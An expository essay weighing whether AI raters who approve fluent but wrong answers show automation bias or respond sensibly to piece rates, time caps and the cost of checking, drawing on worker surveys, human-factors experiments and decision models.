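# Do raters who accept fluent AI answers show bias, or respond sensibly to pay, time limits and the cost of checking?

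## What raters do, how they are paid, and what over-acceptance is

AI laboratories, and data firms that work for them, pay raters to judge, compare or correct the output of AI models. Raters' job titles include search quality rater, AI trainer, annotator and LLM evaluator (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT). A computer can test whether a piece of code runs, but it has no such test for a legal summary or a paragraph of medical advice, so laboratories need people to read them.

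Raters sometimes approve answers that read well but are wrong, and there are two competing explanations. One is that people are biased towards confident, well-organised text, or towards automated aids, and would give them too much credit even with plenty of time to check. The other is that checking takes time the rater's pay may not cover, and most answers are right anyway, so a sensible person working on those terms will let some errors through. Bias calls for training, warnings or a different screen. If the terms of work are at fault, the buyer, meaning the laboratory or data firm that pays for the ratings and sets the terms, has to change them.

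The economic account therefore depends on facts about the job, above all how raters are paid and how long they have for each answer.

### The rating task

In a comparison task, the rater sees a user's question and two answers, and marks the better one. In a scoring task, the rater grades one answer on qualities such as accuracy, tone and relevance. In a correction task, the rater confirms or changes a label or draft proposed by software. Much of the newer work uses rubrics, which are written lists of what a good answer must contain. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine. Some wrote rubrics, some graded other people's rubrics, and some used rubrics to judge chatbot answers. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) excerpted the investigation in March, and the Chinese portal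 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) carried it in translation in October.

Laboratories use raters' judgments to train models and to test them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers use raters' choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how a rater would judge an answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. If raters approve a wrong answer, this training makes similar answers more likely. In testing, a laboratory that compares two versions of a model by the share of answers raters approve will overrate whichever version makes the errors that raters miss.

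Verification cost is the time, effort and earnings a rater gives up to find out whether an answer is right. A sum may take seconds to check, while a paragraph of history with five dates in it may take a quarter of an hour of searching. In 2023, raters working on Bard, then Google's chatbot, received a question, an AI-generated answer and some sentences with their sources, and had to judge how well the sentences supported the answer. They sometimes had three minutes to do this, according to Bloomberg reporting that Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarised.

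The instructions don't always ask for a full check, either. Google used to encourage raters who lacked the expertise to judge a specialised answer to pass it to someone who had it. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports that Google changed this policy in late 2024 and encouraged raters to judge the parts they did understand. A rater can therefore approve a wrong answer while doing what the buyer asked.

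### Measuring over-acceptance

Over-acceptance is the approval of AI output that is wrong. Its measure is the share of wrong outputs that the rater approves. Suppose a rater judges 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong:

| | Rater approves | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Answer is wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The rater approved 12 of the 20 wrong answers, so over-acceptance is 60%. Other figures from the same table look much better. The rater's verdict was correct for 84 of the 100 answers, and 12 of the 88 approved answers, about 14%, were wrong. But someone who approved all 100 answers without reading them would have been correct 80 times, only four fewer than this rater.

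The overall approval rate, 88% here, is a poor guide to over-acceptance because it depends mostly on how good the answers were. Write *p* for the share of answers that are right, *a* for the share of right answers the rater approves, and *o* for over-acceptance. Then

approval rate = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *o*

which in the example is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88. Now let the model improve until 95 answers in 100 are right. A flawless rater approves 95% of them and has an over-acceptance of zero. A rater who approves everything has an over-acceptance of 100%, and the approval rates of the two differ by five points. Go the other way, to hard material on which only half the answers are right, and a rater who approves 45 of the 50 right answers and 15 of the 50 wrong ones has an approval rate of just 60% with an over-acceptance of 30%. The rater who says yes less often is here the one who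 lets more of the errors through.

A rater who rejected every answer would get a perfect over-acceptance score of zero, so that score should be reported with the share of right answers rejected (4 of 80, or 5%, in the table).

In a correction task, over-acceptance means leaving a wrong suggestion unchanged, and in a comparison it means preferring the wrong answer to the right one. If both answers are wrong and the form has no "neither" option, the rater has to choose a wrong answer, so it makes little sense to blame her judgment. The measure also applies only where answers can be factually right or wrong, and much rating concerns tone or style. One former worker for Outlier, the rating platform of the data firm Scale AI, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that managers treated subjective projects as though they were objective.

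Filling in the table requires knowing which answers are wrong. Buyers test raters with gold questions, which are tasks with known answers mixed into ordinary work. A Telus rater in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity study described weekly quality-control tasks that seem to serve this purpose, and a rater at GlobalLogic, another of Google's vendors, said raters had to be 97% accurate. Only gold questions with wrong answers measure over-acceptance, so even a large set can give an imprecise estimate. If the set resembles the real work and one answer in twenty is wrong, 200 gold questions include only ten wrong answers. A rater whose true over-acceptance is 50% will, by chance, score 30% or less, or 70% or more, about a third of the time. A rater who approved everything in that set would be 95% accurate, two points below the GlobalLogic requirement.

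An over-acceptance rate of 60% doesn't show why raters accepted wrong answers. A rater may have checked the answer and been misled, may have lacked the knowledge to spot the error, or may not have checked.

### Piece rates and hourly rates

A piece rate is a fixed payment for each finished task, however long it takes. This is the simplest case for the economic account, because every minute of checking lowers the rater's hourly earnings. Some data workers are paid this way. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín who works for five labelling platforms, told AFP (2025) that she earned between five and 25 US cents per task. World Journal's *熱門新兼職「給AI打分數」看似輕鬆簡單 教授卻嘆：錢不好賺* reports that Amanda Brown, an assistant professor of biology in Texas who took up rating AI answers as a side job, complained that projects with a fixed price per piece took far longer than the price allowed for.

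Not all raters are paid by the piece. The Dutch research group SOMO distinguishes outsourcing firms such as Appen, Telus Digital and Sama, which typically employ or contract workers to deliver a service, from platforms such as Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI, where people work per project or per task. But the distinction isn't strict, because Mercor and Scale AI's Outlier both quote hourly rates.

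The best available figures on hourly pay for ordinary raters in the United States come from AWU-CWA and TechEquity, who surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median week had 29 paid hours. Median hourly pay was $14.60 for part-time employees (45% of the sample), $21 for full-time employees and $20.50 for independent contractors. GlobalLogic's "super raters", who assess Google's AI products, initially earned $28 to $32 an hour, while people it later hired through third-party contractors earned $18 to $22, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*.

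Specialists can earn much more than generalists. Mercor told CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* that its AI training jobs paid $105 an hour on average. Generalists who look for errors in AI search output got $50 an hour, and one listing offered psychiatric experts up to $350. World Journal reports rates of $300 to $500 an hour for the management consultants and investment bankers whom Surge AI recruits. A researcher at Australia's ADM+S Centre who interviewed data workers found that most did general tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects in images, and normally received A$6 a day or less. The rare specialised tasks paid A$400 to A$800 an hour.

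High hourly rates do not always mean high earnings. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is roughly $133 each, or about an hour and a quarter of work at the average rate of $105. The estimate is crude because the $105 is averaged over jobs, not hours worked, but it fits what workers say about long gaps between tasks. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 66% spent at least three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. An earlier study of 250 workers on five platforms, which TIME reported in 2023, found that unpaid activity such as looking for work and taking tests made up 26.8% of working time. Counting that time, workers earned an average of $2.15 an hour.

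### How a time cap turns an hourly wage into a piece rate

Hourly pay seems to remove the economic reason for skipping a check, since a rater loses no money by looking something up. This is true only if she is paid for all the time the check takes.

On many projects, full pay stops at a time limit. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors. Outlier pays its hourly rate up to a time limit for each task. A worker who needs longer can abandon the task or continue at a reduced rate, and if the extra time also runs out, she may get nothing for the whole task. Two workers on different continents confirmed that workers could lose all pay this way, though not on every project. Outlier's own job advertisements in the United Kingdom also warned that lower rates may apply in "project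 overtime phases". A Telus rater told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that he had five minutes to review a video that might run to three hours, and that if he took ten, he expected to be paid for five.

The table below shows what one task earns under four contracts, at $15 an hour with five minutes allotted.

| Contract | Done in 3 minutes | Done in 5 minutes | Done in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, no cap | $0.75 | $1.25 | $2.50 |
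| Hourly, overrun unpaid | $0.75 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| Hourly, task expires at the cap | $0.75 | $1.25 | nothing |
| Piece rate | $1.25 | $1.25 | $1.25 |

After the fifth minute, a contract that doesn't pay for overruns works the same way as a piece rate. Both pay $1.25 per task, so a rater who spends ten minutes on each task earns $7.50 an hour. Spending five more minutes on checking earns nothing and has an opportunity cost of $1.25, which the rater could have earned in that time on the next task. Raters can lose much more where tasks expire. On an Outlier project with a one-hour limit, suppose a rater earning $15 an hour has worked for 55 minutes and still doubts one claim in the answer. If checking it runs past the limit, the rater loses the entire $15. Even a one-in-ten chance of that gives the check an expected cost of $1.50.

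The two contracts differ when a rater finishes a task before reaching the cap. A piece rate always rewards working faster, so a rater who spends three minutes per task makes $25 an hour. With capped hourly pay, a rater who finishes early earns less for that task. If the cap is generous, her pay therefore gives her no reason to skip a quick check, and the economic account predicts skipped checks only where a proper check takes longer than the cap allows. The Telus rater, however, suspected that his employer paid by the estimated time. If that also applies to people who finish early, his wage would effectively be a piece rate.

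In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 69% of respondents had to meet average estimated times for their tasks, and more than half of those felt the times were often too short to do the task accurately. A former Outlier worker described having five minutes to read an essay-length answer, grade it and write feedback. Limits can also tighten during a project. Dzieza interviewed a retail expert whose time per task was cut from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, according to 凤凰网, and almost everyone he spoke to said that demands rose while time and pay shrank as a project went on. A communications consultant told the Turkish news site Bianet that soon after she joined another project, the client sharply cut the time per task, and overruns went unpaid.

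Raters with a short time limit don't have to skip the check. More than 60% of the workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey at least occasionally skipped or escalated tasks because the time was too short, which costs money but doesn't approve a false answer. Others do the checking in unpaid time. Chris, a television writer who worked on Mercor projects, turned off the monitoring software while he read the instructions and whenever he ran over the limit, and kept working for free.

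### Approval, suspension and removal

Chris had a reason for this beyond the day's pay. He had seen colleagues mention on the project's chat channel that a hard task had taken too long, and the next day they were gone. Mercor projects drop people who cannot keep up and bring in new recruits, according to the workers in 凤凰网. At GlobalLogic, the pressure came from the client's side. One contract worker recalled the man in charge of Google's rating projects telling them in a meeting, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". Such threats also affect raters whose pay is not capped, including full-time employees on a plain hourly wage. A slow, careful check raises their chance of losing the job, and that risk can easily outweigh a few dollars of unpaid overrun.

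In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 31% of workers had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. Only 14% found the standards for keeping their job completely clear. A rater who doesn't know what will get her suspended cannot easily weigh speed against accuracy, though she can see the timer.

Some contracts also require a reviewer to approve the work before the rater is paid. World Journal reports this condition for some projects open to professionals like Brown, who had managers reject her work without giving a reason. The rule gives raters a reason to satisfy the reviewer, which encourages accurate ratings only if the reviewer checks the facts and knows the subject. One former Outlier worker, an expert in business, had her ratings marked down by a reviewer who was not an expert in the field.

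Raters can also run short of work. The consultant who spoke to Bianet went from 20 billed hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks, after the project tripled its workforce. When tasks are that scarce and are taken within seconds, even a rater paid by the hour has a reason to finish early, because it gives her more time to catch the next task.

### How far the testimony reaches

Almost all of this evidence comes from workers who chose to talk. AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested their questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and shared it through workers' networks. The sample was not random, and people with a grievance are more likely to answer a union's call, so the figures on short time limits and suspensions are probably too high. The margin of error for a random sample of 160, about eight points either way, does not account for this. Nobody can say how far off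 the figures are, because there is no public register of raters to compare the sample with, and non-disclosure agreements keep many raters quiet. Estimates of the total number of raters vary with who is counted. The Nation (2025) cites an organiser's guess of up to 12,000 AI workers at Google's contractors alone.

The largest survey, Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), leans the opposite way. Oxford Economics compiled it for Scale AI, which owns Outlier, according to The National's *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (2025). It covers 914 American annotators on Outlier and estimates that the industry supported about 200,000 US earning opportunities in 2024. Of those surveyed, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, 94% had other professional or academic activities, and 91% named flexibility as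 a motive. In the union's sample, 45% had no other job. Both pictures may be accurate, since the surveys reached different people. The difference matters for the economic account because a lawyer who rates answers in the evening and a parent who lives on $14 an hour give up different things when they spend ten minutes on a check, and face different risks when a project drops them.

Workers' testimony is enough to establish that some rating contracts set time limits that leave careful checking unpaid. Workers at Outlier, Telus and Mercor, in several countries, have described such limits to different investigators, and Outlier's advertisements support part of their account. Lawsuits against Scale AI make similar allegations. According to Bianet, the company agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included misclassification and unpaid queue time, though the settlement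 does not establish that the claims were true. It is not known what share of the ratings used in current models comes from people on such contracts. Neither interviews nor a survey of volunteers can measure that share, because only the companies that buy the ratings hold the necessary records.

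## The case that over-acceptance is a bias

People followed faulty automated aids long before anyone paid raters to judge chatbots, and some of them were trained professionals with far more at stake than raters have. This suggests that unpaid checking may not cause over-acceptance, and that better pay and more time may do little to reduce it.

### Omission and commission errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person acts on a false report from the aid although other information would have exposed the mistake. Both can happen in correction tasks. Suppose a rater checks the boxes that software has drawn around cars in a street photograph. She makes an omission error if she fails to add a box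 for a car the software missed, and a commission error if she confirms a box around a skip. Approving a chatbot's wrong date for a treaty is closest to a commission error.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the experiments on these errors and on complacency, a failure to monitor automation closely enough. They found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. Neither training nor instructions prevented it. The last finding matters most for raters, because telling them to check carefully is a buyer's cheapest remedy.

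An experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, suggests why warnings and training have such uneven effects. Twenty-four people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid miss faults, while the rest were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen the misses were less complacent about the alarms afterwards and made fewer omission errors. But they were just as complacent as the others about the aid's diagnoses and made as many commission errors. They had learned to distrust only the function they had seen fail. If raters learn in the same way, training them on answers full of invented citations would make them more suspicious of citations but no less trusting of arithmetic. With so few participants, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate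 effect on commission errors.

People adjust to how reliable an aid is, but not by enough. When May and colleagues varied the reliability of an automated system in 1993, participants caught more failures if the system failed more often. But even with an unreliable system, they caught fewer than people who did the whole job by hand.

How far this carries over to rating is uncertain. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and a rater usually has one answer in front of her, though a tight time limit may still leave her short of attention. The two jobs also differ in that an operator uses an alarm system to learn about something else, such as a pump, and can look at the pump's other readings, while a rater judges the AI's answer itself. That ought to make her more suspicious of the answer than an operator is of an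 alarm.

### How a wrong suggestion gets through

The most general explanation comes from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind (System 1) and a slow, deliberate kind (System 2). System 1 relies on shortcuts that work well for most everyday decisions. System 2 takes effort, so people seldom use it. The theory implies that a rater may approve a wrong answer because it looks right, without ever considering whether to check it. On the economic account, she does decide not to check, even if she decides quickly and without much reflection.

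Expertise only partly protects against over-acceptance, because experts also rely on fast pattern recognition. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, cite surveys of medicine that found a diagnostic error rate of around 10 to 15% and attributed 75% of those errors to cognitive factors. Doctors who misdiagnosed often had the knowledge they needed but put the information together badly. But many doctors are pressed for time, so these figures fit the economic account about as well.

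Anchoring is a narrower idea, that people who see a suggestion before forming their own view tend to stay too close to it. A rater who reads that a treaty dates from 1713 will find that date more plausible than if she had first tried to remember it herself. Earlier experiments support this. People who made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation decided better than people who saw the recommendation straight away.

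A third possibility is that people judge the AI as a whole rather than each answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely think through each recommendation and instead follow or ignore the AI based on a general idea of its competence. People then take an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it says. Consistent with this, Vasconcelos and colleagues describe several experiments in which explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, even when humans had written the explanations. Fluent wording might have the same effect.

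This last mechanism is hard to distinguish from good sense. Someone who has seen forty sound answers in a row has reason to expect the next one to be sound. Her rule of thumb is a bias only if it is based on the wrong cues, such as the mere presence of an explanation, or if she keeps using it after the answers get worse.

### The cognitive forcing experiment

If people over-accept AI answers because they don't stop to think, making them stop should reduce over-acceptance. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with cognitive forcing functions, task features that interrupt quick judgments at the moment of decision. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

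The participants, recruited on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten, so someone guessing would get the first right 10% of the time and both right 1% of the time. A simulated AI gave advice that was right on 75% of the questions. Whenever it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates on the plate and suggested replacing something else.

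Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion and an explanation at once, and one version also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three other designs used forcing functions. In "on demand", participants had to click a button to see the suggestion. In "update", they gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the suggestion. In "wait", they watched a message for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared. Each participant answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different design in each block, and the analysis covered 199 people.

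| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All questions** | | | |
| Removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Got the whole decision right | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| **Questions on which the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI named | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got the whole decision right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
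| Followed the AI's whole decision | – | 30% | 26% |

The drop from 49% to 8% is the study's strongest evidence for the bias view. Nearly half the people who worked alone found the right ingredient on these questions, so the task was feasible, but hardly anyone found it when shown a wrong suggestion. The error was also visible, because the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and the main one in the photograph was missing.

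Forcing functions reduced overreliance (following the AI when it is wrong) from 64% to 48% for the choice of ingredient. The drop from 30% to 26% for the whole decision was too small to rule out chance. Even with forcing functions, people did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

Total accuracy did not improve either. The averages in the table imply that on questions where the AI was right, the share of participants who removed the right ingredient fell from about 72% to about 67%. Since the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this loss offset most of the gain on questions where it was wrong. A forcing function on a rating platform could likewise lead raters to reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

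Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave their least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The group averages give this only weak support. On a five-point scale, trust in the AI averaged 3.91 when the suggestion appeared at once and 3.72 with forcing, and willingness to use the system often averaged 3.78 and 3.62. Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants did find the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64). Better evidence for a trade-off is that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when its advice was wrong, but this correlation could equally mean that trusting people follow advice whatever the design.

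The effect of forcing varied somewhat with Need for Cognition, a trait that describes how much a person enjoys mental effort. Among people high in it, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions on the AI's errors from 2% to 11%. The rise among the others was about half as large and could have been due to chance, although both groups got much better at picking the ingredient. The idea that over-acceptance is laziness doesn't fit the finding that, when the suggestion appeared at once, people high in the trait followed the AI's whole wrong decision 39% of the time, against 22% for the others. The others more often made a mistake of their own.

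The payment terms limit what we can conclude about bias from the experiment. Participants earned a piece rate of $2.50 per session, however long they took, and sessions averaged 15 minutes. The best performer in each of three batches won a $3 bonus, which averages about three and a half cents for each of the 260 people recruited. Participants had almost no financial reason to compare the list with the photograph, so the economic account would also predict their behaviour.

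### Predictions that separate bias from cost

A sensible defender of the bias view would claim that much over-acceptance would remain even if checking took almost no effort and errors were expensive for raters. This is compatible with raters responding to money. Suppose one glance at a linked source would settle whether a claim is true, and each missed error cost the rater a day's pay. A rater who weighed effort against pay would look nearly every time. If raters still approved a third of the wrong answers under these conditions, pay and time could not explain why.

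If over-acceptance is a bias, it should also vary with things that have no bearing on whether the answer is right, such as whether the rater sees the AI's verdict before or after giving her own, whether an empty explanation accompanies it, and what she thinks of AI in general. A test of this has to keep the effort of checking the same and use features that really are irrelevant. Trusting a neat layout, for example, is a mistake only if wrong answers are laid out as neatly as right ones.

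### The demand for an optimal rate of checking

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the way their field used the word "complacency". An operator with several instruments to watch can't look at all of them at once. Suppose the best schedule, given her other tasks, is to glance at one gauge every 20 seconds, and a fault shows on it for five seconds. She will catch one fault in four, even though she is doing the job as well as anyone could. Before calling her complacent, a critic has to work out how often she should look and show that she looks less often. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

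The same article describes a near miss on a railway near Doncaster in May 2015. Track workers had walked back from their site without incident while trains were still running, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch. The whole team later agreed that complacency had played a part. British rail investigators reviewed accidents and near misses among track workers back to 2005 and found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of them. The bias view depends on cases like these, in which people risked their own lives. But the investigators looked only at days when something went wrong. To show that the crews took too many risks, they would also need to know how often crews had walked back safely and how much work would have been lost if the line had been stopped.

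In the forcing experiment, whether participants followed the AI too much or too little depends on the standard used. A participant who accepted every suggestion without looking at the photograph would have had an overreliance of 100%. She would also have removed the right ingredient on 75% of the questions, compared with 56% for people who saw the suggestions at once, and got the whole decision right on 75%, compared with their 35%. Judged by total accuracy, the participants followed the AI too little. A buyer of ratings can't use that standard, because a rater who approves everything gives no information about which answers are wrong. But the standard is reasonable for a worker who wants to get as many verdicts right as possible in the time she has.

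At least one study has made the comparison that Moray and Inagaki asked for. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) assigned a cost to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, calculated the best pattern of looking, and compared it with data from earlier participants. The best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constantly reliable automation departed further from it than others did, which supports the bias view. But they became more efficient as the session went on. Complacency should have made them less efficient, because growing trust would have led them to look at the automated task less. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring. Their optimum depends on the costs they assigned, and a rater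 who fears removal from a project for slow work faces quite different ones.

Stronger evidence for bias comes from people who check and still get it wrong. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) traced commission errors to several causes. Some operators didn't gather all the information they needed to verify the aid's diagnosis. Others had the contradictory readings in front of them but discounted them, or looked at them without taking them in. A sensible decision to check less often can't explain this second group's errors, because they had already spent the time. A rater who behaved like this would open the source, read the sentence that contradicts the answer, and approve the answer anyway. Paying her for the extra minutes would not help much. Defenders of the economic account can reply that thinking takes more effort than looking,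 so a person who glances at a reading without working out what it means is still saving effort. This reply accounts for inattention better than it accounts for someone who noticed the contradiction and explained it away.

### Forcing functions as a change in the cost of thinking

Vasconcelos and colleagues, who favour the economic account, suggest that forcing functions can be seen as "manipulations for cost". Someone on a flat fee normally gains by answering fast, but in the "wait" design she can't move on for 30 seconds, so she may as well use the time to study the plate. In the "update" design she has to give her own answer before she can proceed, and comparing it with the AI's then takes very little extra work. In the "on demand" design she has to click to see the AI's advice. These designs get people to think for themselves more by making it easier or compulsory, so no bias has to be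 overcome.

Anchoring also explains these results, because each design hides the suggestion at first. The experiment therefore can't show whether the cause is anchoring, fast thinking, or the time and effort involved. Two findings fit poorly with the time-and-effort explanation. A 30-second wait takes much longer than a click, yet Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the designs, although the study had little power to detect one because each participant saw only two of them. Participants also rated the task as no more difficult with forcing than without it (2.84 against 2.86), which is odd if forcing works by making people think harder.

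If the economic account counts any reluctance to think as a cost, then every skipped check was too costly by definition, and no experiment could find a bias. The account can be tested only if researchers measure the cost separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain, for example in seconds or in the money people would give up to avoid the effort.

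## The case that accepting without checking is a reasonable choice

On the economic account, a rater checks an answer if she expects to gain more than she loses by checking. Economists and psychologists describe this decision as satisficing, optimisation or rational inattention. These descriptions differ in how much the rater has to work out, and therefore in how she should respond when the buyer changes her pay.

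### Satisficing, optimisation and rational inattention

Economists traditionally assumed an "economic man" who knows almost everything relevant to his choice, has stable preferences and can calculate which option will suit him best. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), doubted that people decide this way. He proposed that they use an aspiration level instead, the "boundary between what is considered satisfactory and unsatisfactory" (quoted from Competition Policy International's reprint). A house seller might decide that $15,000 is an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it, without estimating what later buyers would pay. Simon called this satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

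A satisficing rater approves any answer that meets a set standard, such as "I've read it through and nothing looks wrong". She doesn't estimate what another five minutes of checking would be worth, so a bonus for accuracy affects how she checks only if it makes her raise her standard.

Jon Krosnick, who studies survey methods, applied the idea to questionnaires in 1991. He argued that people take shortcuts when a question is hard, or when they lack the ability or motivation to think it through. They pick the first reasonable option, agree with whatever statement they read, or give every item the same score. Rating forms are a lot like questionnaires, so a rater who gives every answer four out of five for accuracy may be taking the same shortcut.

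An optimising rater needs at least a rough idea of how often answers are wrong, how likely she is to find a mistake, and what will happen to her if she misses it. She checks only if the expected gain outweighs the time and effort. A bonus has no effect unless it is big enough to reverse that comparison, in which case her behaviour changes at once. Simon called this approach substantive rationality, which concerns what action a situation calls for. According to a summary by the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, he contrasted it with procedural rationality, which concerns how people with incomplete information and limited ability to calculate make decisions.

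In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Herbert Simon pointed out that managers can look for the best solution to a simplified problem or a good-enough solution to a realistic one. He did not think either approach was always better. A formula that assumes every answer is equally likely to be wrong is an example of the first approach.

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) traces the theory of rational inattention to the economist Christopher Sims. In this theory, a person chooses how much attention to give a task and stops when a little more would take more effort than it is worth. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) gives the example of someone who checks some of the possible labels for an image but not all of them. Similarly, a rater might look up the drug dose in a medical answer and skip the paragraph on the drug's history. Under this theory, if her pay rises, she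 checks somewhat more, adding the most important checks first.

Models of rational inattention usually measure the cost of attention by how much uncertainty it removes, in bits. Settling a question on which the rater is split 50-50 removes one bit, while settling one on which she is already 90% sure removes about 0.47 bits and so costs about half as much. Chen and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind and only two possibilities (the answer is right or wrong), AI advice can't make a rational person's decisions worse on average if she knows how reliable the advice is. With three or more possibilities, advice can make decisions worse. In their medical example, a patient may be at low risk, severely ill or unsuited to the treatment, and some advice can make a doctor confident enough to stop ordering tests that would have improved her decision.

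Many real checks take the same time however confident the rater is. Looking up a treaty takes as long if she is 90% sure of its date as if she has no idea. AI advice can then reduce accuracy even when there are only two possible answers. Suppose she earns $1 for choosing the correct one of two equally likely dates, and looking it up takes time worth $0.20 to her. Without AI, guessing is worth $0.50 and looking it up is worth $0.80, so she looks it up and is always right. Now an AI that is right 90% of the time suggests a date. Accepting is worth $0.90, which is $0.10 more than looking it up, so she accepts and is wrong one time in ten.

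The versions of this case are easy to confuse. Vasconcelos and colleagues call people "satisficers" but also describe them as weighing costs and benefits, perhaps subconsciously, and choosing the strategy with the highest value to them. A satisficer, who stops once an answer meets a fixed standard, need not have weighed costs and benefits at all.

Interviews with people who use AI in their work give some support to the idea that people weigh whether checking is worth the effort. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. They also described lapses they hadn't noticed at the time. One had stopped checking properly until the AI cited an article that did not exist, which they said "snapped me out of it". People can describe a considered choice afterwards even if they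 never made one, so the interviews are weak evidence of how participants decided.

### When a person should accept a less accurate AI

In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) derive a rule for when an optimising person should accept an AI's answer to a task and when she should solve the task herself. She earns a reward γ if the final answer is right and incurs a penalty β if it is wrong. Solving the task takes effort, which lowers her payoff by λ whether or not she succeeds.

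| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | γ | −β |
| Solve alone | γ − λ | −β − λ |

Write P_AI for the chance that the AI is right and P_H for the chance that she is right if she solves the task. Accepting is worth, on average,

P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β = P_AI × (γ + β) − β

and solving is worth

P_H × (γ − λ) + (1 − P_H) × (−β − λ) = P_H × (γ + β) − β − λ.

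She should accept if the value of accepting is at least as high as the value of solving. The −β appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves P_AI × (γ + β) ≥ P_H × (γ + β) − λ. Dividing by γ + β gives the rule:

accept if P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

If effort were no burden to her, she would accept only an AI at least as accurate as she is. λ/(γ + β) is how much accuracy she will give up to save the effort. It shrinks as the task gets easier or the stakes rise, but it reaches zero only if effort is no burden.

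In the standard condition of the experiment that tested this model, participants earned 6p for a right answer and lost nothing for a wrong one, so γ = 6p and β = 0. Holstein and colleagues did not put a money value on the effort of solving a problem. If it was worth 1p, then λ/(γ + β) is 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. Someone who would be right 80% of the time on her own should then accept answers from any AI that is right at least about 63% of the time. If the AI is right 65% of the time, accepting its answers earns her 3.9p on average, while solving the problems herself earns 4.8p, or 3.8p after subtracting 1p for effort.

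She knows that accepting leads her to make more mistakes than she would have made alone. Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance and attribute it to the incentives, since it occurs even if the person is perfectly rational and fully informed. So evidence that people follow an AI that is worse than they are does not by itself show bias.

The rule depends only on the sum of the reward and the penalty (γ + β), so a £0.06 reward with no penalty has the same effect as a £0.03 reward with a £0.03 penalty. But people often mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that biases and attitudes to risk could lead people to depart from the rule, and that people may not simply subtract effort from money.

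### Checking an answer that is already there

A rater already has an answer and has to decide whether to check it. Checking may take far less work than producing an answer herself. Confirming that a quotation appears on a cited page takes seconds, even if finding the quotation would have taken an hour. But checking can also take more work, for instance if the answer makes a dozen claims where she would have written three sentences.

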